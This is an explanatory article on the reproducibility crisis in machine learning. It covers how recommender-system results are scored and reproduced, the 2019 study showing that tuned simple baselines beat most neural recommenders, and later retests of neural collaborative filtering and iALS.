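# The reproducibility crisis in machine learning research

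## What does it mean to reproduce a machine learning result?

The reproducibility crisis in machine learning commonly refers to two problems with the field's published results. Outsiders often cannot obtain a paper's results again. Even when they can, the results often don't show the progress claimed, because older and simpler methods do just as well once properly tuned. Machine learning is the branch of computing that builds programs by fitting them to data instead of writing out their rules by hand. Most of its evidence comes from experiments that run entirely on computers, which one would expect to be easy to repeat.

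### The usual paper

In most empirical machine learning papers, the authors propose a new method, run it alongside existing methods, called baselines, on datasets that other researchers also use, and print a table of scores. If the new method has the best score in most columns, the authors claim an advance on the state of the art, meaning the best results known so far. *We share our code online* (Shehzad, Breuer and colleagues, 2025) describes such an advance as the central claim of many papers on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, songs or products to users.

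Each score in the table comes from a procedure with several steps. The researchers split the dataset into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They fit the model on the training set, adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the data well. Beforehand, they have to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how large each adjustment is) or, in a method that looks for similar users, how many of those users to consult. They try various values and keep the ones that score best on the validation set. They score the finished model on the test set, which stands in for data that nobody has seen yet, only after choosing the settings. If they chose settings by test score instead, they would be choosing them partly for their luck on those particular examples, and the printed number would be too high.

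A method's tuning budget is the number of hyperparameter settings researchers try for it, or the computing time they spend trying them. Baselines have hyperparameters too, and a reader usually cannot tell from a results table whether the researchers put as much effort into tuning the baselines as into tuning their own method.

Chance also affects results. Training usually starts from random numbers and goes through the examples in random order. The random seed fixes those choices, so a different seed gives a somewhat different score. Even using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same score. Gundersen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology who studies reproducibility, points to work in which researchers got a program to behave identically on every run on one machine, but got completely different results, again identical on every run, on another.

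Anyone who wants to get the same number as a paper needs its code, data, exact splits, settings and sometimes the trained model, which together make up the paper's artifacts. Shehzad and colleagues argue that sharing only the code of the new model is usually not enough. This seems clearly right, since the paper's claim is a comparison and depends as much on how the researchers ran the baselines as on how they ran their own model.

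### Scoring a list of recommendations

Much of the best-documented evidence concerns top-n recommendation, the task of giving each user a short ranked list of items. The data are records of who watched, bought or clicked on what. Researchers hide one or more of each user's items, train the system on the rest, and check whether the hidden items appear in the list.

Suppose they hide one film that a user has watched, and the system then gives that user a list of ten films with the hidden one at rank 3. Hit rate at 10 asks only whether the film is in the list, so it is 1. Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, also gives credit for position. A hidden film at rank r earns 1/log2(r+1), which at rank 3 comes to 1/log2(4) = 0.5. At rank 1 the film would earn the full 1, and at rank 10 about 0.29. If the system had ranked the film twelfth, it would have dropped off the list and both measures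 would be 0. ("Normalized" means that one divides by the score of the best possible ordering. With a single hidden film that score is 1, so the division changes nothing.)

Recall at 10 is the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the top ten. If the user has one hidden item, recall equals the hit rate. If the user has four and one appears in the top ten, recall is 0.25. Precision at 10 is the share of the top ten that are hidden items.

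Researchers average these figures over all users, and different measures can favour different methods. Suppose four users have one hidden film each. Method A ranks the films 1st, 3rd, 12th and 40th on their respective lists, for a hit rate of 0.5 and an NDCG of (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375. Method B ranks them 10th, 10th, 10th and 40th, for a higher hit rate of 0.75 but a lower NDCG of about 0.22. An author could truthfully claim that either method is better by reporting only one measure.

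Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, cite a review showing that research on evaluating recommender systems relies heavily on a few datasets, such as the MovieLens film ratings and Amazon product data, and on the metrics NDCG, precision and recall. But researchers can still prepare the data, split it and measure the outcome in many different ways. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, the study that set off much of the later checking of recommender papers, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) complained that this variety makes it hard to tell which method is best.

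### Rerunning, reimplementing and replicating

A reproduction, in the broad sense, is an attempt by other people to obtain a paper's result with the same method and data. The easiest way is to download the paper's code and run it. A matching score confirms that this code gives this score on this data, but not that the code does what the paper describes. Rerunning the code would also repeat any bug in the scoring script.

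Reimplementing a result is more demanding than rerunning the original code, because other researchers write a new program from the paper's description. If they get the same result, the evidence for it is stronger, since two independently written programs are unlikely to share a mistake. A failure is harder to interpret, because the original result may be wrong, the paper may omit an important detail, or the new researchers may have made an error.

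Replication goes further and tests the same claim under changed conditions, such as on new data. It makes most sense after a reproduction has worked. *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that people who cannot get a result on the same data should not expect to get it on new data.

Many researchers use "reproduced" and "replicated" in ways that differ from the official definitions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes the proceedings of many computing conferences, awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) counts a result as reproduced when "an independent group can obtain the same result using the author's own artifacts", and as replicated when the group obtains it using artifacts it made itself. ACM's *Artifact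 Review and Badging* uses a third term, repeatability, for researchers repeating their own computation.

In 2020 ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match the usage of other sciences, on the advice of the National Information Standards Organization, a US standards body. Conferences adopted the change at different speeds. *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2020), from RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, used "replicability" for repeating an experiment with the original code and data, and "reproducibility" for repeating it in new contexts. The first notice of the 2022 call, which a website for the field posted that February as *CfP* (2022), kept the old wording. The version RecSys later put on its own site exchanged the two definitions, with a note that the organisers did this to follow ACM. That same year, *Call for Reproducibility Track Papers*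 from SIGIR, ACM's own conference on information retrieval, kept the old meanings. So did *Call for Reproducibility papers* from ECIR, its European counterpart, although it directed authors to ACM's guidelines for consistent terminology.

So the date and venue of a paper affect what its title means. A "reproducibility paper" at RecSys in 2021 might well have applied a method to new datasets, while the same label in 2022 meant rerunning the original code on the original data. Even after the swap, the ACM and RecSys definitions don't quite agree. ACM distinguishes the terms by who made the artifacts, and RecSys by whether the context has changed. A team that writes its own code and runs it on the original data has replicated the result by ACM's definition, but fits neither RecSys category neatly. A team that runs the original code on a new dataset fits a RecSys category, but neither of ACM's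 neatly.

The distinction between reproducibility and replicability may matter less than it seems, because few studies do only one. Said and Bellogín examined the 51 papers that RecSys accepted to its reproducibility track between 2020 and 2025, and found that the studies often added models or evaluation criteria to the earlier experiments instead of strictly repeating them. The organisers seem to agree, since RecSys' *Second Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) describes reproducibility and replicability papers as a single type of contribution.

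Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) make no distinction between reproducibility and replication. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, they call an experiment reproducible if independent investigators, following the original documentation, can draw the same conclusions from it. Their definition shifts the emphasis from matching numbers to matching conclusions, which is a larger change than swapping the two terms.

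ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), now superseded, required reproduced results to agree with the originals within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, with no difference that would change the paper's main claims. Some tolerance is unavoidable. Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026), in *From Guidelines to Practice*, cite a large analysis in which only 14.03% of reproduced scores exactly matched the originals and 59.2% were worse. Random seeds alone would account for many of the mismatches, but not for why so many of the reproduced scores were worse.

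### Getting the number again and keeping the improvement

ACM's condition about the main claims is harder to apply than it seems, because a typical paper's main claim is that its new method beats the baselines. Outsiders can reproduce every number in the table without learning whether that claim is true.

Suppose researchers propose a neural recommender, a model built from layers of simple connected units, and report an NDCG at 10 of 0.240. They report 0.210 for their baseline, an old nearest-neighbour method that recommends to each user what similar users liked, so the gain is 14%. Another team downloads the code, runs everything and gets 0.239 and 0.210. The reproduction has succeeded by any reasonable tolerance.

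Then the team reads the settings and sees that the original researchers tried sixty combinations of hyperparameters for their own model but only one for the baseline, 20 neighbours, because that was the software's default. The team tries sixty settings for the baseline as well, chooses among them using the validation set, and finds that 300 neighbours work much better.

| NDCG at 10 (invented) | In the paper | Authors' code, rerun | Rerun with a tuned baseline |
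|---|---|---|---|
| New neural model | 0.240 | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| Nearest-neighbour baseline | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.251 |

The second team got the same number, but the improvement disappeared, even though nobody had cheated or made a programming error. Sharing the code did not prevent the problem, but it allowed the second team to find it.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose the second team had got only 0.225 for the neural model, well below the paper's score, and 0.212 for the baseline after thorough tuning. The team would not have reproduced the reported score, but the claim that the new model is better would still have held, with a smaller margin. Researchers therefore need to check separately whether they get the same score and whether the improvement holds in a fair comparison, with the same data, splits and measures, and a comparable tuning budget for every method.

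The invented case is plausible. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) examines recommenders that try to infer what a user wants at a given moment. The study adopted ACM's definition of reproducibility and used the original code and data. None of the five complex models it benchmarked outperformed properly tuned methods that use no neural network.

### How talk of a crisis reached the field

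The phrase "reproducibility crisis" came to machine learning from other sciences. In 2016, 1,576 researchers answered an online questionnaire on reproducibility run by the journal *Nature*. According to Scientific American's *Is There a Reproducibility Crisis in Science?* (2016), over 70% of them said they had tried and failed to reproduce another group's experiment. Gundersen reports that 52% saw a significant crisis, 38% a slight one and 3% none, while 7% did not know. He reasonably questions whether a crisis can be slight. He also warns that people with strong feelings about reproducibility were more likely to take part, and that the article did not explain how *Nature* made sure that only researchers answered. The poll is decent evidence that many scientists were worried, but little evidence of how many results were wrong.

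In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said that "machine learning has become alchemy" while accepting an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the largest machine learning conferences, according to the technology news site Synced (2017). He complained that researchers relied on techniques that worked without anybody knowing why. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that, in the history of technology, working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them.

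LeCun took the talk as a complaint about missing theory, but Rahimi and his co-author Benjamin Recht later wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they mainly wanted better experiments. They regretted that empirical work had become synonymous with "beating benchmarks", and asked for controlled experiments like those physicists use to explain complex systems. The addendum does not mention outsiders failing to obtain published numbers.

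In February 2018, the *Science* news report *Artificial intelligence faces reproducibility crisis* (2018) compared the field's situation to the crises in psychology and medicine and attributed the problem to unpublished code and sensitivity to training conditions. The report was prompted by a meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in New Orleans, where Peter Henderson of McGill University showed that the performance of programs that learn by trial and error depends heavily on the exact code, the hyperparameters and the random numbers at the start of training, according to an extract on McGill's news page (2018).

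At another 2018 conference, ICLR, volunteers tried to reproduce papers under review, and the organisers of this challenge asked the 98 participants much the same questions as *Nature* had asked. Gundersen reports that before the attempts, 22% saw a significant crisis and 49% a slight one, so they were less worried than *Nature*'s respondents. Afterwards, 30% were more convinced that there was a crisis and 8% were less convinced. He considers this poll less biased than *Nature*'s, though people who volunteer to check papers are not a random sample either.

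People soon conflated the two complaints of that winter. In *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, published in *Science* in May, Hutson (2018) distinguished the alchemy problem from the reproducibility problem, in which researchers cannot replicate each other's results because experimental and publication practices are inconsistent. The distinction is sound but limited, since Rahimi and Recht's remark about benchmarks is close to the case of the untuned baseline, where every number reproduces and the table still misleads. Whether "crisis" is a good word has been disputed ever since, though by 2026 Coakley and colleagues opened their abstract with "the reproducibility crisis" without explaining the phrase.

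## What did the 2019 study of neural recommenders find?

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, presented at RecSys in September 2019, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to run 18 neural methods for top-n recommendation from leading conferences. They got only seven to run to their satisfaction, and six of those often lost to much simpler methods. At the time of the alchemy talk, people who spoke of a crisis could cite polls and worrying examples, but nobody had gone through a whole line of machine learning research paper by paper.

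### Picking and running the papers

The three researchers manually searched the 2015 to 2018 proceedings of the RecSys, SIGIR, KDD (data mining) and WWW (web) conferences. They kept every long paper that both proposed a deep learning method for top-n recommendation and evaluated it with measures such as precision or recall. They excluded related tasks, such as recommending to groups.

The researchers counted a paper as reproducible if its code worked with minimal changes at most and at least one of its datasets was available, along with the original split or enough information to rebuild it. If code or data were missing, they wrote to all the authors and waited 30 days. A paper failed if its published code was only a skeleton of the model, or if all its data belonged to a company that kept them private. The researchers did not try to reimplement anything. They wrote that a paper's description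 should be enough in theory, but that in reality many tiny details of the code and the data splitting can change the outcome.

Seven of the 18 papers (39%) could be reproduced. These were three of the four from KDD, two of the four from WWW, one of the three from SIGIR and one of the seven from RecSys. RecSys, the conference that specializes in recommender systems, had the lowest rate, but the researchers acknowledged that the numbers are too small to rank the conferences.

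The researchers then reran each paper's experiment with its original data, measures and list lengths. They separated the original training code from the scoring code so that they could score the neural and simple methods with the same program. For the neural methods, they used the hyperparameters reported as best in the original papers.

The study tested each method in its original paper's experimental setup. Putting all the methods into one common experiment would have produced a ranking, but it would not have tested what each paper had claimed, because the papers' experiments differed so much. *Methodological Issues in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2020), a short summary of the study, lists the differences. One paper hid a single item per user and ranked it among 100 items that the user had not touched. Another hid a fifth of all interactions and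 measured recall on lists of 20 to 100 items, and a third held out whole users. Scores can only be compared within the same experiment, so a score of 0.87 in one of these papers and 0.18 in another do not show which method is better.

### The simple methods

The crudest baseline, TopPopular, recommends the most popular items to everybody. It ignores the user entirely, so any personalised method ought to beat it.

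ItemKNN, the item-based nearest-neighbour method, recommends items similar to those the user already has. Two films count as similar if the same people watched them. For films i and j, the similarity is

s_ij = (r_i · r_j) / (‖r_i‖ ‖r_j‖ + h)

where r_i is a list with one entry per user, 1 if the user watched film i and 0 otherwise. The top of the fraction is then the number of people who watched both films, and the product in the bottom is the square root of one film's audience multiplied by the square root of the other's. To score a film for a user, one adds up its similarities to the films the user has watched, counting only the k closest neighbours.

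The shrink term, h, lowers similarity scores that rest on few viewers and could be coincidence. Suppose two obscure films have the same two viewers and no others. Without h, their similarity is 2/2 = 1, the highest possible value. Two well-known films with 400 viewers each, 200 of them in common, get only 200/400 = 0.5, although the evidence that they belong together is far stronger. With h = 10, the obscure pair drops to 2/12 = 0.17, while the well-known pair drops only to 200/410 = 0.49. This correction can greatly affect the quality of the recommendations, and it is easy to leave out. One of the seven papers compared its model with an ItemKNN that had no shrink term, and another varied only the number of neighbours.

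UserKNN does the same with users, looking for people with similar histories. Some of the neural methods also used information about the items, such as the text of an article, so the researchers added ItemKNN variants that use item features, either alone or joined to the list of users.

P3alpha replaces the similarity formula with a random walk. The walk starts at a user and steps to a random film that user has watched, then to a random viewer of that film, then to a random film that viewer has watched. If the user has watched four films, the first film has ten viewers, and the chosen viewer has watched five films, the probability of this path is 1/4 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/200. A film's score is the sum of the probabilities of all three-step paths that end at it. The method also raises the probability of each step to a power, alpha. A larger alpha makes paths through very popular films or very active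 users count for less.

Popular films still collect many paths because many people have watched them. RP3beta corrects for this by dividing each film's score by the film's popularity raised to another power, beta. With beta at 0.5, the score of a film with 100 viewers is divided by 10, and that of a film with 10,000 viewers by 100. With beta at 0, the method is the same as P3alpha. Both methods need little computing power and appeared at good venues (in 2014 and 2017), yet few researchers used them as baselines.

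The researchers tuned each of these methods separately for each dataset. They used Bayesian search, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next, and tried 35 settings for each method, the first five at random. The search covered neighbourhood sizes from 5 to 800, shrink terms from 0 to 1,000, and alpha and beta from 0 to 2.

For two of the seven papers, the researchers added SLIM, a linear model from 2011, to the comparison. For each film, SLIM fits a regression that predicts whether a person watched it from the other films that person watched. The coefficients serve as similarities between films, and penalties on their size help keep the model from fitting noise. SLIM is more sophisticated than the nearest-neighbour methods because it learns from data, but it is not a neural network.

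### How the seven methods fared

The table gives one or two representative results for each of the seven, from the 2019 study. The last column leaves SLIM out.

| Method | Dataset and measure | Neural method | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL (KDD 2015) | CiteULike-a, recall at 50 | 0.054 | 0.214, item features |
| CVAE (KDD 2017) | CiteULike-a, recall at 50 | 0.077 | 0.184, features and users |
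| NeuMF (WWW 2017) | Pinterest, NDCG at 10 | 0.554 | 0.565, RP3beta |
| NeuMF (WWW 2017) | MovieLens 1M, NDCG at 10 | 0.437 | 0.399, RP3beta |
| CMN (SIGIR 2018) | CiteULike-a, NDCG at 10 | 0.694 | 0.735, RP3beta |
| CMN (SIGIR 2018) | Epinions, hit rate at 10 | 0.495 | 0.664, TopPopular |
| MCRec (KDD 2018) | MovieLens 100K, precision at 10 | 0.308 | 0.333, ItemKNN |
| SpectralCF (RecSys 2018) | MovieLens 1M, recall at 20 | 0.184 | 0.291, RP3beta |
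| Mult-VAE (WWW 2018) | Netflix, recall at 50 | 0.414 | 0.356, RP3beta |

CDL and CVAE recommend scientific articles using both the content of the articles and records of which users saved them. The paper on CVAE, the newer method, reported that it beat CDL, and the 2019 study confirmed this. But at a list length of 50, a nearest-neighbour method that used the same two kinds of information and needs no training found more than twice as many of the hidden articles as CVAE. The neural methods did better on some of the sparser data and on lists of 100 or more, but few users would read lists that long, and neither the CDL paper nor the CVAE paper justified using them.

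CMN, which adds a form of neural memory to older techniques, scored below at least two personalised baselines on every measure on both CiteULike-a and Pinterest. On the third dataset, from the consumer review site Epinions, CMN beat all the personalised baselines, with a hit rate at 10 of 0.495 against 0.437 for ItemKNN, but recommending the most popular products to everybody scored 0.664. The original CMN paper had not included that baseline.

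The likely reason is that popularity is spread more unevenly over the items in Epinions than in CiteULike-a. The Gini index, which runs from 0 if all items are equally popular to nearly 1 if a few have almost all the popularity, was 0.69 for Epinions and 0.37 for CiteULike-a. CMN also recommended items that were 8% to 25% more popular, on average, than those the personalised baselines recommended. It seems to have won that part of the comparison by favouring popular products, and TopPopular recommends only the most popular ones.

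NeuMF matters more than the others because so many later papers used it as a baseline. It is the strongest version of neural collaborative filtering (NCF). NCF starts from matrix factorisation, which gives every user and every item a short list of numbers and predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. NCF replaces that fixed formula with a neural network, on the argument that a network can learn whatever function suits the data.

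On Pinterest, ItemKNN and RP3beta were slightly better than NeuMF on every measure. On MovieLens 1M, a set of a million film ratings, NeuMF clearly beat all the nearest-neighbour and random-walk methods. Because researchers had used that dataset so heavily, the team also tested SLIM, a linear model published six years before the NCF paper. SLIM reached an NDCG at 10 of 0.447 against NeuMF's 0.437, and a hit rate of 0.716 against 0.712. The gaps are small, but the NCF paper had claimed an improvement over existing methods, and SLIM did at least as well as NeuMF.

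Mult-VAE was the one clear success. It learns to compress a user's history and reconstruct it, with some randomness in between. The researchers reproduced its published results on the datasets they tried, and it beat their best simple baseline by 10% to 20%. Whether it improved on SLIM depended on the measure. On Netflix ratings, Mult-VAE had a solid lead in recall, 0.414 against 0.400 at a list length of 50. On NDCG at 100, the measure for which both had been tuned, Mult-VAE scored 0.3756 and SLIM 0.3745. SLIM was slightly ahead on NDCG at 20.

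The "six out of seven" count includes NeuMF, although NeuMF beat every nearest-neighbour method on one of its two datasets. It also includes MCRec, which uses side information such as film genres and lost to only one of the simple methods, ItemKNN. The result is best read as showing that six papers had claimed a general advance that did not hold up against a few well-tuned baselines. It does not show that the six methods were useless.

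### Mistakes in the original experiments

Because the team worked with the original code and data, it could see mistakes that no reader of the papers could have found.

The most striking result concerned SpectralCF, which treats users and items as a network of connections. On two of its three datasets, even TopPopular beat it on every measure. On the third, MovieLens 1M, SpectralCF's recall at 20 was 50% higher than the best baseline's. This was also the only dataset for which SpectralCF's developers had published their split into training and test data.

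Their paper described a random split with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. Films should have much the same relative popularity in both parts of such a split, so a film with 500 ratings should have roughly 100 in the test set, and one with 50 about 10. In the published split, the popularity of many films differed widely between the two parts. A truly random split had a Gini index of about 0.79 in both parts. The published training set was close to that, but the published test set had 0.92. With so many ratings, chance would hardly ever produce a gap that size.

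The researchers then made their own random splits, following the paper's description, and retuned SpectralCF. Its recall at 20 fell to 0.184, against 0.185 for TopPopular and 0.291 for RP3beta. They asked the original authors about their split but got no explanation. The cause is unknown, and a script error seems as possible as any other cause. If the original authors had not shared their split, outsiders would have seen only that the method failed to reproduce and could not have learned why.

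The other, more ordinary mistake, found in the code for both NCF and MCRec, was choosing the number of training epochs on the test set instead of the validation set. An epoch is one pass through the training data. A neural model's score usually rises for a while, then levels off and fluctuates from one epoch to the next, so the number of epochs is a hyperparameter. NCF's code picked the epoch with the best test hit rate. MCRec's code took the best test value of each measure separately, regardless of epoch, so the published precision and recall may not have come from the same trained model.

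MCRec's code also computed NDCG in an unusual way that the paper did not mention. It divided by the score for the best ordering of only the hidden items that the system had recommended, whereas the standard formula uses all the user's hidden items. Suppose a user has four hidden films and the system finds one, at rank 1. The standard NDCG is 1/2.56, or 0.39, because three films are missing, but MCRec's code gives 1. The 2019 study's team used the standard formula and chose the number of epochs for both methods on validation data.

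### The longer study

Seven methods are few, so the researchers worked with Simone Boglio on a much longer paper, first posted in November 2019 and published in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* in January 2021. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) added two conferences, IJCAI and WSDM, which brought the sample to 26 papers. Twelve of them, or 46%, passed the same kind of test.

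They also strengthened the baselines. They now ran SLIM on every paper's data, along with two forms of matrix factorisation, iALS and PureSVD, and EASE^R, a linear model whose weights are calculated directly, without gradual training. Each method got 50 search steps, 15 of them random. In total they fitted 41,000 models, which took 253 days of computing on one cloud machine.

Nearest-neighbour and similar methods beat eight of the twelve neural ones. With linear models and matrix factorisation included, simple methods beat eleven. Mult-VAE was again the exception, but only on MovieLens 20M, where it beat every baseline that existed when it came out. Its NDCG there was about 2% to 3.5% higher than SLIM's, depending on the list length. On Netflix, SLIM now had the higher NDCG at every list length. EASE^R beat Mult-VAE in most comparisons, but it dates from 2019, so the Mult-VAE paper could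 not have included it.

As in the first study, the overall count leaves out some wins. CDL and CVAE beat all the baselines on a dataset with only one training interaction per user. DMF, a neural form of matrix factorisation, won clearly on Amazon film ratings, with a hit rate at 10 of 0.782 against 0.735 for iALS. The DMF paper's preprocessing had removed 80% of the interactions, which left very sparse data. The researchers thought this result worth following up, since it might show where such models do help.

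In the longer journal version of the study, two simple methods that had seemed to lose to MCRec on its film data beat it. P3alpha's precision at 10 rose from 0.214 in the RecSys paper to 0.331, and UserKNN's rose from 0.291 to 0.344, while MCRec's barely changed, from 0.308 to 0.311. The gains presumably came from the wider search and some changes to the methods themselves. The researchers had criticized badly tuned baselines, but some of their own had also fallen short of what they could do, so the first paper was, if anything, too favorable to the neural methods.

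Some of the new papers also used flawed test data. In the Amazon music data used to test DELF, another neural method, 52% of the items in the test set never appeared in the training data. DELF learns only from past interactions, so it could not have learned anything about those items, yet it tended to rank them near the top. With them included, DELF seemed far better than every other method, with a hit rate at 10 of 0.744 against 0.372 for iALS. When the researchers removed them, DELF's hit rate fell to 0.331, while iALS's barely changed, at 0.371. The split for CoupledCF's grocery data had faults affecting 8% of the users. Some had only the correct answer to rank, so even random guessing would score perfectly, and others had no correct answer at all.

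Choosing the number of training epochs on the test set was common. It appears in the descriptions of seven of the twelve methods, so it looks more like a habit that authors copied along with each other's code than a series of separate mistakes.

The neural methods also usually took far longer to train. On MovieLens 1M, NeuMF needed four hours, SLIM four minutes and EASE^R about 12 seconds, even though the neural models had a graphics processor and the baselines did not. DMF took almost five days on the same data, while iALS took four minutes and beat it on both measures. Mult-VAE was an exception, training on MovieLens 20M in 21 minutes, against almost two hours for SLIM. Slow methods are a problem for research as well as for users, because when tuning a baseline takes days, researchers may be tempted to copy its settings from an earlier paper that used different data.

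### Replies from the criticised authors

Xiangnan He, the lead author of the NCF paper, replied on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, according to a Chinese-language blog post, *NCF算法与简单MF的对比* ("NCF compared with simple MF"). He praised the researchers' willingness to question established work but called their title sensational. He mainly objected that they had tuned ItemKNN and the other old methods very carefully but had not tuned NCF properly, which he considered careless and disrespectful to existing work. The blogger agreed that NCF had not been tuned enough.

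He had a point about the uneven tuning. The simple methods got a fresh search on every dataset, while NCF ran with the settings from its own paper. But He and his co-authors had reported those settings as the best, on the same data and under the same evaluation. The 2019 paper disclosed this choice and left retuning the neural methods to later work. The choice also seems right for testing the published claim that NCF with those settings beat the alternatives.

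After the RecSys paper came out, NeuMF's developers sent Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues a new configuration, with hyperparameters from different ranges and small changes to the training procedure. The group reports that it improved NeuMF's results slightly but did not change their conclusions. They also acknowledge that any of the neural methods may have better settings than the published ones. Later retests of NCF took up the question of how good these methods could be.

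NeuRec's authors supplied runnable code and detailed settings and answered questions, but the researchers still could not get the published scores, and nobody worked out why. NeuRec's authors said in emails that they had trained for many epochs and reported the best test results. CDL's and CVAE's authors had already noted in their code that an evaluation error had inflated their published scores without changing the order of the methods. MCRec's authors later released some of the missing code. For ten of the 14 papers that failed the longer study's reproducibility test, the authors never replied.

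### How much weight the numbers can bear

The 39% and 46% figures are the shares of papers for which outsiders could obtain a working experiment. A paper with missing code counted as a failure even if its results were correct, so the 39% figure does not mean that 61% of the papers were wrong. The longer study also counted NeuRec, DMF and CoupledCF among its twelve reproducible papers even though they did not give exactly the published numbers, because the test required a usable experimental setup but not matching scores. The Epinions result is less clear than it seems. The data split used for CMN had not been shared, and according to the longer paper, the researchers could not get the original scores with a rebuilt one.

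The comparison also favours the simple methods in one respect, because the neural method had to beat every baseline. No baseline won everywhere, and one that was best on one dataset was often mediocre on the next, so someone who had to pick one in advance would have done worse than the best-baseline column suggests. The original claims are still unsupported, since a new state-of-the-art method has to beat every existing one, but the results don't show clearly what to use instead.

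The studies compared accuracy only. *Reenvisioning the comparison between Neural Collaborative Filtering and Matrix Factorization* (2021) criticizes the whole line of work for this, because people who study recommendation also care about diversity, novelty and coverage (how much of the catalogue the system ever recommends). A neural method could tie with ItemKNN on recall and still be the better recommender. The objection applies equally to the papers under test, which also argued from accuracy. Ferrari Dacrema and the critics would probably agree that accuracy is not all that matters, since the summary of the study includes the complaint that no user ever saw the recommendations in the papers it covered.

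Finally, the sample covers only one task, a handful of conferences and four years. The researchers wrote that the weaknesses they found were not unique to deep learning. The papers all date from 2018 or earlier, when fewer authors shared their code. Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) have since run the same kind of test on recommenders from SIGIR 2023 and 2024.

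## Have recommender results held up better since 2019?

Recommender results have not held up much better since 2019, though several original claims survived retests. The retests also revealed a problem that the 2019 team had only touched on. Researchers often compare a new method with a badly tuned, half-trained or faulty copy of an older one, which may itself be neural.

### Neural collaborative filtering

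The lead author of the NCF paper had objected that the 2019 team tuned the old methods carefully and his own method hardly at all. Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, avoided this objection by using the NCF paper's published scores for its neural method, along with its data splits and scoring code, and retraining only the old method.

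The dispute is about how to turn a user's and an item's embeddings (lists of numbers) into a score. Matrix factorisation takes their dot product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products, while NCF feeds both embeddings into a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network. NeuMF combines the two. Rendle and his co-authors, all at Google, trained the dot-product model with the same type of loss as NCF, tried embeddings of 16 to 192 numbers, and chose every setting on validation data.

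The dot product did better on both datasets, on both measures and at every embedding size, except that a NeuMF assembled from two separately trained models had a better hit rate on MovieLens 1M at an embedding size of 192. The NCF paper had used the test set to choose its training epochs, so the Google team also compared against the NeuMF scores from the longer 2019 study, which did not have that flaw. In that comparison, matrix factorisation had a hit rate at 10 of 0.729 against NeuMF's 0.709 on MovieLens, and 0.890 against 0.878 on Pinterest.

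A large enough perceptron can approximate any continuous function, including the dot product, but it has to learn that function from data. The team drew random embeddings, labelled each pair with its dot product plus some noise, and trained perceptrons to predict the label. For embeddings of a useful size, accurate predictions required a large network and a great deal of data. A dot product has no weights to learn. In one of their set-ups, the perceptron takes in 2d numbers and has layers of 4d, 2d and d units, which comes to 8d² + 8d² + 2d² = 18d² weights, or 73,728 when d is 64.

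They also found a likely reason why the NCF paper's own version of matrix factorisation had done so badly. That version gives each term of the dot product a learned weight, w. Training penalises large embeddings to prevent overfitting, but it doesn't penalise large weights. Halving every number in both embeddings and multiplying every w by four leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter. Training can therefore shrink the penalty towards zero without changing the predictions, which removes the protection against overfitting.

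These results don't prove that a learned function is always worse than a dot product. *Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering* (2021) compares the two mathematically and concludes that very large versions have similar expressive power, with trade-offs on each side. Rendle and his co-authors concluded only that the dot product is probably the better default, and they allowed that better tuning might improve the neural models. The dot product also takes much less computation to use, because fast algorithms can find the items with the largest dot products in a big catalogue.

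Anelli, Bellogín, Di Noia and Pomo, a team in Bari and Madrid, then rechecked the earlier results. For *Reenvisioning the comparison between Neural Collaborative Filtering and Matrix Factorization*, they retrained seven methods with the best settings from the earlier work. On MovieLens, matrix factorisation got a hit rate of 0.731, almost exactly the Google figure. NeuMF got 0.695, lower than the 0.709 from the 2019 study.

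The neural model, NeuMF, compared better on some measures other than accuracy. On MovieLens, it recommended a larger part of the catalogue than any other method. It also spread its recommendations more evenly across items than matrix factorisation did, although matrix factorisation was better at suggesting little-known items.

### An old baseline, retuned

The 2019 study and the Bari team had both tested iALS, a matrix factorisation method from 2008, and neither got outstanding results from it. In *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed that it could do much better.

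iALS picks embeddings that make the following sum as small as possible, where ŷ is the dot product for a user and an item:

Σ(ŷ − 1)² over observed pairs + α₀ Σŷ² over all pairs + λ × (size of the embeddings)

The first term pulls the score of everything a user has watched towards 1. The second, weighted by α₀, pulls all scores towards 0, and the third, weighted by λ, is the penalty against overfitting. If α₀ is zero, the model can predict 1 for everything, and if it is huge, the model predicts 0 for everything. Good results depend on balancing α₀ against λ. The Google researchers tuned these by hand, watching each term during training, because they thought earlier automated searches had failed. They also used far longer embeddings, with 2,048 numbers for MovieLens 20M and 8,192 for the Million Song Data. They kept the data splits and measures from the earlier papers.

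| Benchmark and measure | iALS, earlier result | iALS, retuned | Best neural method | EASE^R (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 20M, recall at 20 | 0.363 | 0.395 | 0.414 | 0.391 |
| Million Song Data, recall at 20 | 0.211 | 0.309 | 0.276 | 0.333 |
| MovieLens 1M, hit rate at 10 | 0.711 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
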